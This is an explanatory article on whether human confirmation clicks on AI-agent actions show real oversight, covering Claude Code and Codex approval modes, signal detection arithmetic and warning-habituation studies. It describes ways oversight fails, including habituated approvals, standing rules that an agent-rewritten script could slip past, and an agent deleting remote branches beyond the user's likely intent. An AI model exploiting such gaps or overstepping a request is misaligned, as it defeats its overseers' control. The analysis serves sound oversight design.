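# What human confirmation steps establish about understanding of AI-proposed actions

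## What a confirmation step is and what it is asked to show

A confirmation step is any point where software stops until a person approves or refuses something. Web browsers use these steps for suspicious sites, and phones use them before an app can read someone's contacts. Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or editing files, now use them too. For example, before deleting a folder, an agent may have to show its user the command and wait for a response.

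People often treat an approval as a sign that somebody checked the action. How reliable that sign is depends on what the person could see, whether they looked, and what they understood. Relevant research comes from usable security, which studies how people deal with warnings and permission requests, and from newer studies of AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approvals, connects the two. It argues that agent approvals inherit the known weaknesses of consent screens and add a new one: the information a person needs to judge an action may be outside the action itself.

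### How an agent proposes an action and what holds it back

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, gives the model a list of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a shell (the program that takes typed commands for the operating system). To use one, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that work on a person's own computer. The model writes a tool call, and the harness may ask the user to approve it. The harness then runs the call and returns the result to the model, which writes the next call. A session can last for hundreds of rounds. Because the harness runs the calls, it can hold a proposed call while the user decides.

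Most harnesses settle many calls without asking anyone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness checks each call against rules that deny it, rules that require approval ("ask" rules) and rules that allow it, in that order, and applies the first match. A broad rule against a command therefore overrides a narrower rule allowing it. An organisation can also add its own checking scripts, known as hooks, which run before the rules and can refuse a call. Anthropic notes that a hook's "allow" does not exempt the call from the deny and ask rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, a rival product, uses a sandbox to limit what the agent can technically access and an approval policy to determine when it must stop and ask. Under the usual preset, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the working folder without asking, but must ask before it edits files elsewhere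 or uses the network.

Anthropic's documentation reproduces one of Claude Code's confirmation dialogs. The dialog is titled "Bash command", after a common shell, and shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and the options. All three yes options run the command. The second also stops Claude Code from asking about commands that begin the same way, and the third hands later decisions to an automated reviewer. If the person answers no and types a reason, the model receives the reason and carries on with the task. If they give no reason, the agent usually stops and waits for new instructions. A refusal therefore reliably stops one action, but the agent may still try to reach the same goal another way.

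### The main forms

The dialog just described is a permission prompt, where the person decides on one action just before it runs. A plan approval comes earlier and covers a list of intended steps. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the model reads files and writes a plan, and in most configurations the harness blocks edits to the source code until the person accepts the plan. With the same click, the person also chooses between automated review of what follows and a separate prompt for each edit. A plan shows less detail than a command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, such as the right command aimed at the wrong folder.

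A standing rule is an instruction given in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a class of actions. People can write one deliberately or create one in passing by choosing "don't ask again" on a permission prompt. For a shell command, Claude Code saves that choice to a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so the choice covers actions that no agent has yet proposed.

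Users can also review the finished result. Anthropic offers a mode for people who would rather let the edits happen and read the list of changed lines afterwards, and OpenAI advises users to treat the agent's changes like any other proposed change from a colleague. Strictly, this review is a confirmation step only if something waits for the user's answer, and ordinary edits don't wait, because the files have already changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes the agent's changes wait in a holding area until the user commits or discards them. It still prompts the user before some actions, because some, such as reading a password, can't be undone.

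Automated review, in which a model or program judges each action instead of the person, is now common enough to change what "approved" means. Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made it the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so descriptions of Claude Code as asking before every command or edit by default are out of date. Codex still sends its requests to the user unless someone changes the setting.

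These forms coexist because asking a person to confirm every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each step in a long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of what the agent is about to do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, describes a version of this already in use, in which the agent runs alone until a trigger, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, halts it.

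### Five things a click might show

Suppose a log contains an entry for a deleted folder, with the word "approved" and a user's name. An observer might take the entry to show any of five things:

1. The dialog appeared.
2. The person authorised the action.
3. They looked at what the dialog displayed.
4. They understood it.
5. They judged that it fitted what they had asked the agent to do.

The harness can establish the first two by itself, because it displayed the dialog and received the keypress. Both events look the same whether the person studied the command or pressed Enter while reading their email. Codex can export a log entry for each decision that records the outcome (approved or denied) and the source (a user or a configuration), but neither value depends on anyone having read anything. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an essay on delegation to agents, points out that a person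 who understands nothing about an agent's output can satisfy a system that only requires them to approve or reject it. It also notes that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, so a click alone does not prove ignorance either.

The last three are also distinct. A person can look carefully at a long shell command without being able to understand it, or understand a command fully and approve it without comparing it with the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log that shows why the comparison matters. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete all the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command's effect was clear enough and related to the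 user's goal, but that did not mean the user had authorised it.

A confirmation step can fail to establish even authorisation when the log looks clean. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may record only that someone clicked before an action that the click could not change. It reports that its author's own approval queue failed an audit, though one case does not show how often this happens. The audit traces a proposed action through to its effects. It checks whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a changed action needs new approval, because without these two properties the person has agreed to the action but does not control it.

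### What authorisation is good for

When the approval does control whether the action goes ahead, it is useful even if the user skimmed the request and didn't understand it. It establishes who allowed the action and when, which helps in assigning responsibility and reconstructing events. OpenAI uses Codex logs this way internally. When security software flags unusual activity on a computer, an AI system that sorts these alerts reads the original request, the agent's activity, the approval decisions and the results to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

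Medicine and research ethics similarly distinguish permission from understanding. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, describes informed consent as a specialised standard that requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to, and that is often stricter than what general legal contexts require. An approval click may count as permission and still fall well short of this standard.

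The record accurately names the person who approved the action, but it is a poor basis for blaming them for effects the dialog never displayed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the question "allow this action?" to a known security fault called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The person answering the question is the deputy, because they cannot see what authority they are lending.

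### What Article 14 requires

European law sets a standard for oversight that goes beyond a record of approvals. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14* as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

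- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The Act adds a confirmation step for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

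Outside that case, Article 14 does not require approval of individual actions. It requires the provider to make understanding possible, but does not require proof that a particular person understood a particular action. A large number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because it suggests that people had a chance to say no but doesn't show whether they could interpret what they saw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a consent screen at the start of a task cannot give people the power to intervene once the task is running.

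Article 14 does not apply yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Article 14 will cover an agent only if the agent falls into one of these categories.

### The parts of comprehension, and a prompt that hides them

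Comprehension, as a researcher can test it, means being able to say what an action will do, what it will change, whether it fits the person's request and whether they can undo it. All four questions have checkable answers. Software practitioners want to know much the same things. In interviews and a follow-up survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that they wanted to know whether an action matched their intention, whether they could reverse it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists more demanding questions for the person who gives permission, including how safe each step is and what its ramifications could be. Those matter too, but they are harder to score because often nobody knows the right answer when the person clicks.

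The question about the request overlaps with the fifth item on the earlier list. Knowing whether one asked for an action is part of comprehension, while comparing the action with the request before clicking is part of judgement. A quiz given afterwards can measure the knowledge, but it may not reveal that the person first thought about the request during the quiz.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public incident reports, an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The first word starts Python, and the second is a conventional name for the script that installs a Python project. The command looks routine to a programmer, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

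| Part of comprehension | What the line shows | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| What the action is | A Python script will run | The script, and any other code it loads |
| What it changes | Nothing | The files, settings and accounts the code touches, inside and outside the project |
| Whether the person asked for it | At most, that the agent may be installing something | Their own request, set beside what the script does |
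| Whether they can undo it | Nothing | A list of the effects, and backups for the reversible ones |

Two versions of the script could produce the same confirmation prompt. One copies the project's files to the usual place. The other does the same, then sends a stranger the private key the user uses to log in to remote servers. The developer's click is also the same whether they read the script a minute earlier or only recognised its filename.

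Showing more text does not necessarily help. Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a Codex prompt that proposes a command just to replace one word in one file. The command combines an existence check, an error message, an edit and a search. An expert could work out this command because everything is on the screen, but could learn nothing more from the `setup.py` line by studying it longer.

A standing rule widens the problem. Claude Code matches its rules for shell commands against the text of the command, so a rule that allows `python3 setup.py` would still allow it after somebody, possibly the agent, had rewritten the script. When a user switches to automated review, Claude Code drops saved rules that give blanket permission to script interpreters such as Python, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

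## How much an approval can tell an observer

A developer's approval of the `setup.py` prompt can still be evidence about the script, even though the prompt shows little. If developers approve harmless scripts more often than harmful ones, for whatever reason, then learning that a developer approved this one should make an observer a bit more confident that it is harmless. The size of that increase depends on the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is the approval rate for acceptable actions divided by the approval rate for unacceptable ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, "harmless" and "harmful" stand for acceptable and unacceptable below, although an action that nobody asked for can be unacceptable without doing damage.

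### From an approval to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives two equations. The vertical bar means "given that".

- P(harmless | approved) = P(approved | harmless) × P(harmless) ÷ P(approved)
- P(harmful | approved) = P(approved | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(approved)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels P(approved). What remains is a rule about odds, meaning the number of harmless actions for each harmful one:

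odds after an approval = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If a person approves both kinds of action equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval doesn't change the odds. The overall approval rate, P(approved), is the easiest number to get from logs, but it cancels out of the calculation.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful. Reviewer A approves 97% of the harmless ones and 86% of the harmful ones. Reviewer B approves 86% of the harmless ones and 24% of the harmful ones. These rates are illustrative, but researchers have found similar ones in experiments where they planted harmful proposals to see whether people would refuse them.

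| Average result | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proposals approved, of 990 | 960 | 851 |
| Harmful proposals approved, of 10 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.13 | 3.58 |
| Harmful share of approved proposals | 0.89% | 0.28% |
| Harmful share of refused proposals | 4.5% | 5.2% |

Before review, 1% of the proposals are harmful, so the odds that a proposal is harmless are 99 to 1. Reviewer A's approval raises them to about 112 to 1, and Reviewer B's to about 355 to 1. More than 99% of the actions Reviewer A approved were harmless, but mostly because 99% of the agent's proposals were harmless to begin with. An approval that cut the harmful share from 1% to 0.01% would need a likelihood ratio of about 100. To reach that ratio, a reviewer who approved 97% of harmless proposals would have to approve fewer than 1% of harmful ones.

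Reviewer A's refusals are better evidence than the approvals. Reviewer A refuses 14% of harmful proposals and 3% of harmless ones, so a refusal is nearly five times as likely when the proposal is harmful. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a proposal is harmful from 1% to 4.5%. An organisation that keeps its approvals as proof of oversight and discards its refusals may be losing the more useful records. Still, about 95 of every 100 actions that Reviewer A refuses are harmless, because harmless proposals are so common.

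### Ability to tell actions apart and willingness to approve

Reviewer B differs from Reviewer A in two ways that the likelihood ratio combines into one number. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity (d′) as how well the observer can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) as the threshold at which the observer reports a target. Here the target is a harmful action, and reporting it means refusing it. If H is the share of harmful actions a person refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, the usual formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

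Reviewer A has a d′ of 0.80 and a c of 1.48. Reviewer B has a d′ of 1.79 and a c of 0.19, so Reviewer B is both better at spotting harm and much readier to refuse. Under the model's assumptions, one can ask what each quality is worth alone:

- If Reviewer A kept the same eye for harm but became as ready to refuse as Reviewer B, the harmful share among approved actions would be 0.58%. The price would be about 276 refusals of harmless proposals.
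- If Reviewer B kept the better eye but became as lenient as Reviewer A, the share would be 0.73%.

An approval from a skilled reviewer who rarely refuses can therefore give an observer less information than one from a mediocre but cautious reviewer. Training might raise a reviewer's sensitivity (d′), but someone who sees the problem and approves anyway may instead need more time or a manager who accepts delays.

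### Three explanations for a high approval rate

If the observer has only the log, and 97% of its entries are approvals, there are several possible explanations. Nearly all the proposals may have been safe, so that approving them was correct. The person may not have looked, or may have looked carefully and been unable to tell whether the proposals were safe, as with the `setup.py` prompt. If the proposals were safe, no remedy is needed. If the person did not look, the remedy is fewer or better-timed prompts. If the person could not tell, only better information or more expertise would help.

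The explanations can also be true at the same time. A long run of safe proposals gives a person good reason to stop looking, and the log would look the same after they stopped. To tell the explanations apart, an observer needs an independent judgement of which proposals were harmful and a measure of whether the person looked, such as eye tracking or questions about what the dialog displayed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by researchers at Hugging Face and Data & Society, recommends that organisations watch for a declining rate of disagreement with the agent, which it treats as a sign of growing acquiescence. The rate would also decline if the agent improved, so the trend alone cannot show that reviewers are becoming more acquiescent. The paper also proposes planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer misses. This is a stronger test because it directly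 measures how often the reviewer approves bad proposals. Ordinary use supplies too few bad proposals to estimate that rate precisely. If an observer found 10 harmful proposals in a log and the person had approved 9, the 95% confidence interval for their true approval rate for harmful proposals would run from about 56% to almost 100%.

### Correct decisions without comprehension

A reviewer with an excellent likelihood ratio may still not understand the actions. Someone who refuses every command containing the word "delete" will catch many destructive proposals without knowing what they would have deleted. Pairing each planted action with a harmless one that contains the same alarming words would reveal this rule, because the reviewer would refuse both. Similarly, a nervous newcomer who refuses one planted action may have been ready to refuse any action at that point.

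An approval can also be right when the person giving it doesn't understand the action. A developer may approve a command because the agent has worked well on similar tasks for months, or because a colleague has already checked the script. That trust is justified, but the developer could not say which files the command changes.

Comprehension does not guarantee a good ratio either, because a person who fully understands a risky command may still approve it to meet a deadline. The ratio measures how decisions correspond to outcomes, so comprehension needs a separate test.

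### Habit

One explanation of why people stop reading confirmation prompts is habit. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, made an early and influential version of this argument in *The Humane Interface*. He argued that answering "yes" to a routine request, such as a delete prompt, becomes part of the act of deleting, so the user no longer makes a separate decision. His son Aza Raskin, in the *A List Apart* article "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo", describes closing a document and clicking "Okay" as "a single continuous gesture" that the hands have memorised. The user notices the mistake a moment after making it.

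Jef Raskin doubted that making a confirmation harder to perform automatically would work. In the errata on InformIT's page for *The Humane Interface*, he writes that an unpredictable confirmation draws attention to itself, so the user may forget to consider whether the original command was correct. Aza Raskin gives the example of the game Guild Wars, where to delete a character, players must type its name, and they concentrate on the typing. He recommends letting people undo the action instead, but this works only for reversible actions.

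Both Raskins argue from everyday experience and general claims about habit. Laboratory studies have since measured habituation, the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, restated the case in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (Artima, 2005), but thought there were several arguments against it, especially in its extreme form. Agents also complicate the case, because the command in a permission prompt changes from one prompt to the next, and an unusual one might break the habit. However, the keypress that accepts the command usually stays the same.

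### The cost of reading

People might also skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally. If the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of a harm of size H by Δp, then following it is worthwhile only when the effort is less than Δp × H. He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up 10 hours of each victim's time. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so any precaution that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day uses more time than the attack does.

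The same calculation applies to permission prompts. Suppose that 20 seconds of reading would turn Reviewer A into Reviewer B. If 1% of proposals were harmful, reading would stop one extra harmful action in about every 161 prompts, which would take 54 minutes of reading. Reading would save time only if a harmful action took longer than that to fix, even before counting the time lost to extra refusals. If one proposal in 10,000 were harmful, stopping one extra harmful action would take about 90 hours of reading.

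Herley's best example is the certificate error, the warning a browser shows when it cannot verify a website's identity. He knew of no case in which one had saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all were false alarms. He did not think the advice itself was bad, but he thought the people giving it had ignored the value of users' time and considered the worst-case harm rather than the average harm users experience.

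For agents, the average harm from approving actions without reading the prompt is hard to know. A few disasters, such as a deleted production database, could account for most of it, and a user who has not yet had one will underestimate it. The losses may also fall on an employer or a customer, just as banks absorbed most of the fraud losses in Herley's examples. In that case, skipping the prompt can be rational for the user even though it leaves people worse off overall. Herley also infers from users ignoring advice that they judge it not worth the effort, but people acting from habit would ignore it too.

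### Rare targets

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even if they are trying hard to find it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people searched for a target among other objects, as baggage screeners do. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in the 2005 study rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

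Most of the change seems to be in the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80), with no reliable change in sensitivity. The size of the effect is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, but its direction is much more certain. If the effect carries over to permission prompts, a reviewer who rarely sees harmful proposals will become more likely to approve one, without becoming less able to recognise it.

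People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a developer might notice when an agent goes beyond its task in a familiar way, but miss it when the agent does so in an unfamiliar way.

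This may not apply to agents. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without such feedback, the shift reverses, and they start counting more items as members of the rare category. Judging a single command seems at least as similar to classification as to search, and users often do not learn whether an approval was a mistake.

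Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation of the effect. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with targets on either 10% or 50% of trials, and after a quarter of the trials asked what the person had been thinking about. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The study relied on self-report and did not randomly assign people to mind-wander, so the causal claim is still tentative. People also took longer to report that no target was there when their minds wandered, so a slow approval may reflect mind wandering rather than care.

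Deliberately slowing people down has had mixed results. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays reduced the criterion shift. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

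### Wear on the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the most pessimistic argument, that overseeing an automated system wears down the abilities oversight needs. It builds on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. The paper gives the example of experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

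The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on user approvals, a tired person's quick approval counts as a success, so training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Harmful proposals would then become easier to approve, and the likelihood ratio would move towards 1 even if the reviewer had not changed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, the two cases differ because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to approve actions while it carries out a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the evidence comes from related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and from developers' own reports of boredom and fatigue. It makes a lasting loss of skill plausible,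 but it doesn't measure how much worse people become at judging an agent's proposals.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

In everyday use, people see permission prompts for months, and the prompts are repetitive, take longer to read than to accept, and seldom concern anything harmful. Because these conditions occur together, a log full of approvals is consistent with every explanation of why people approve. An experiment can distinguish between the explanations by changing one condition and holding the others constant.

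| Account | Change that should help people catch harmful actions | Prediction particular to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Habit (Raskin) | Fewer repetitions of the same response | People approve actions they would have refused after a moment's thought, and notice at once, even when the stakes are high |
| Cost of reading (Herley) | Quicker reading, or larger losses for the person who clicks | Long-time users start reading again when the price changes, and newcomers who expect little harm skip even their first prompt |
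| Rare targets (Wolfe) | More frequent harmful proposals | Catches and false alarms rise together, with effort, stakes and the number of prompts unchanged |
| Wear on the overseer | Regular practice without the agent | People who have overseen agents for months do worse even on a test with ample time and a reward for accuracy |

More than one explanation may apply to the same person. A developer might start skipping prompts because reading them takes too much effort, then keep skipping them out of habit after moving to a project where a mistake would do serious damage.

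## Laboratory measurements of attention to repeated warnings

Habituation can happen without any action, unlike the habit that the Raskins described. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) place habituation at the attention stage of processing a warning and habit at the behaviour stage. They distinguish both from a conscious decision to ignore the warning, which was Herley's explanation.

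### What the instruments record

Researchers have measured habituation to warnings with brain scanners and eye trackers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. When people see the same picture again, the brain areas that process it usually respond less, an effect called repetition suppression. Scientists still disagree about the cause. The cells may need time to recover, or the picture may have become predictable.

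An eye tracker counts fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on pictures they have seen before, even pictures they don't consciously recognise. Eye tracking is therefore useful for studying repeated warnings, because a questionnaire can't detect a drop in attention that people haven't noticed themselves.

Someone who remembers what a warning says needs fewer fixations to take it in, so fewer fixations don't always mean that the person has missed something. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people might pay less attention to a familiar warning and still obey it, because they have already decided how to respond. They therefore also measured adherence, the share of warnings that people obey. But adherence could fall because of habituation, habit or a decision that the warning doesn't matter.

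### Five days in a brain scanner

In their first experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day's session had 260 three-second displays. Twenty security warnings each appeared four times a day without changing. Another 20, which the researchers called "polymorphic", also appeared four times a day, but with a different alteration each time: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom.

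The other displays showed ordinary software, including 20 pictures a day that the participants had never seen. These new pictures helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, since a tired viewer should respond less to everything. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to rate how severe each picture's content was, and participants gave a rating 99.8% of the time.

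Attention to the warnings fell over the week. The average number of fixations on a warning dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and the time people spent looking at it fell from 2.35 seconds to 2.08, out of the three seconds available. Activity in the brain's visual areas declined as warnings recurred within a day, and activity in the insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface, declined from one day to the next. Even after as many as 20 viewings, people still looked at the warnings for more than two-thirds of the available time.

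Much of the decline came early. In an earlier conference paper, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) describe a large drop in brain activity and fixations after the second exposure. The participants and procedure match those in the 2018 paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. But the 2017 paper also reports that Anderson's team had seen the same early drop, followed by smaller declines, in a separate imaging experiment. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) used eye tracking in *Your Memory is Working Against You* and also found that habituation set in after a few exposures and progressed quickly. If permission prompts have the same effect, a developer's attention would start to fall within the first few prompts.

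Attention to warnings partly recovered after a night without them. In the 2018 paper's fitted model, people lost about 0.76 fixations between the first and fourth viewing of a warning on a given day. They regained an average of 0.37 overnight, roughly half the loss, so attention still fell over the week. In the eye-tracking data, the overnight recovery also shrank as the week went on. The scans showed no reliable trend of this kind, although they showed no significant recovery on the fifth day.

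Warnings that changed their appearance held attention modestly better. In the paper's model, 20 viewings reduced fixations by about 2.2 for a standard warning and 1.7 for a changing one. Attention to changing warnings did not recover any better overnight. Brain scans also showed less habituation to changing warnings, as they had in *From Warnings to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), a single-session study of 25 people. With only 15 participants, however, the multi-day study provides weaker evidence for this difference than for habituation itself. In seven of the eight brain regions where responses to the two kinds of warning seemed to diverge within a day, the p-value was between 0.02 and 0.08.

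The scanner experiment has more basic limitations as a guide to permission prompts. Its standard warnings were exact repeats, so participants who looked less closely the tenth time missed nothing new. They also didn't have to decide whether to proceed, and they saw 160 security warnings in half an hour, far more than people see outside a laboratory.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured decisions and showed warnings at a more realistic pace. Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it had no connection to the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three unfamiliar apps, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested.

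The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The researchers invented these four permissions, which real Android apps don't request, to be inappropriate for any kind of app.

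Of the 134 students who enrolled, 102 took part long enough to be included in the analysis. The store showed 55 of them a standard warning whose design never changed, and 47 a warning whose appearance changed each time. The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 per person per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a risky permission.

Across both groups, adherence (here, the share of risky apps that people refused) fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks. The table shows each group separately, and its last column gives an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of an approval. Calculating the exact ratio would also require the approval rate for safe apps, but the analysis covered only risky ones, so the column assumes that people approved every safe app.

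| Warning | Risky apps refused | Risky apps installed | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, at the start | 87% | 13% | 7.7 |
| Standard, after three weeks | 55% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Changing, after three weeks | 76% | 24% | 4.2 |

At the start, an approval was fairly good evidence that an app was safe, at least if people seldom refused safe ones. After three weeks with the standard warning, the same people were approving nearly half of the risky apps, so their approval was much weaker evidence. The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, against 1.97 for the safe ones, so a test of their knowledge would have found little wrong.

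These results also bear on whether an unusual command would break a developer's habit. The standard warning kept the same design while the permissions it listed changed from app to app, much as the command changes inside an agent's permission prompt. The changing text was not enough to keep people refusing. Similarly, in an earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which the paper reviews, only 14% of people who had seen a dialog many times in quick succession immediately recognised that its message had changed.

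A break seemed to help here as well. The odds that a student would refuse the app were about 2.2 times as high when a risky warning came after a break of a day or more. The evidence is weak because the result was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

### Other reasons for the fall in adherence

Explanations other than habituation are also possible. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings did not signal real danger. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. Refusing an app also took time, because the student had to find another to complete the day's three. A student who weighed that trouble against a harm that never arrived might have installed the app knowingly, as Herley would predict.

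The paper's answer is that neither group faced consequences, yet adherence stayed higher in the group whose warnings changed. This is a good argument that the warning's design caused the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. The groups started level and students were randomly assigned their warnings, so design is the most likely cause. The argument is weaker as an explanation for the 11-point drop in the group whose warnings changed. Those students may have become used to the changing designs or concluded that the apps were harmless.

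*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a warning they had just seen. They gave many reasons, which depended on the context, and the study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, in modern warnings. This counts against treating habituation as the default explanation whenever somebody clicks through a warning. Browser users may have had a sensible reason to continue, unlike the students, who had explicit instructions to stop. The survey doesn't contradict the scanner results, though, since people cannot report a loss of attention they haven't noticed.

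### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

Habituation to one message can also carry over to others that resemble it, which psychologists call generalisation. A person may therefore already be habituated to a rare warning the first time they see it. Two papers by largely the same researchers, both titled *The Fog of Warnings*, examine whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to warnings in this way.

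The first, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), describes an online experiment with 600 people. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, supposedly on live websites. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Each participant also saw one of four imitation Firefox security messages or, as a control, a picture of a yellow duck. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notifications, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notifications.

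Two of the messages looked much like the score notification. One asked for the user's location, and the share of people who allowed it rose from about 25% to 46% after 14 notifications, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. The other asked to install a browser extension, and acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, although this increase would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. People also moved the mouse faster across the security messages when those messages came later. They did not speed up for the duck, which suggests that they weren't simply tired.

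Acceptance did not rise for the two messages that looked different from the notification, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs embedded in the file). The researchers conclude that visual similarity drives the carry-over. This is plausible, but the messages also differed in what they asked for. Only about two people in 60 agreed to save the program, whether the message came early or late, so a moderate carry-over to that message would have been hard to detect. The researchers also note that some of the faster responses may reflect practice at the task.

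The second paper, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (December 2025), describes a separate, larger project with two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. It reports that habituation to frequent notifications does carry over to security warnings people have never seen, and that this can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Knowing that a message is a security warning may therefore not protect people from paying it too little attention. Making warnings look different from notifications reduced the carry-over, as did giving people a different way to respond to them.

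The 2025 paper extends the earlier work to field settings, but it is not an independent check. Vance, Anderson, Jenkins and Kirwan co-wrote all the brain-imaging and eye-tracking studies here and both papers on carry-over. The methods vary enough that one faulty instrument could not explain all the results, but a replication by another team would still add more than another experiment by this one.

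### From security warnings to agent prompts

Permission prompts seem likely to produce carry-over, because an agent's dangerous prompt may look almost identical to the harmless ones before it, apart from the command. However, none of these experiments used agent prompts, so they don't show whether users refuse less often as a session with an agent goes on.

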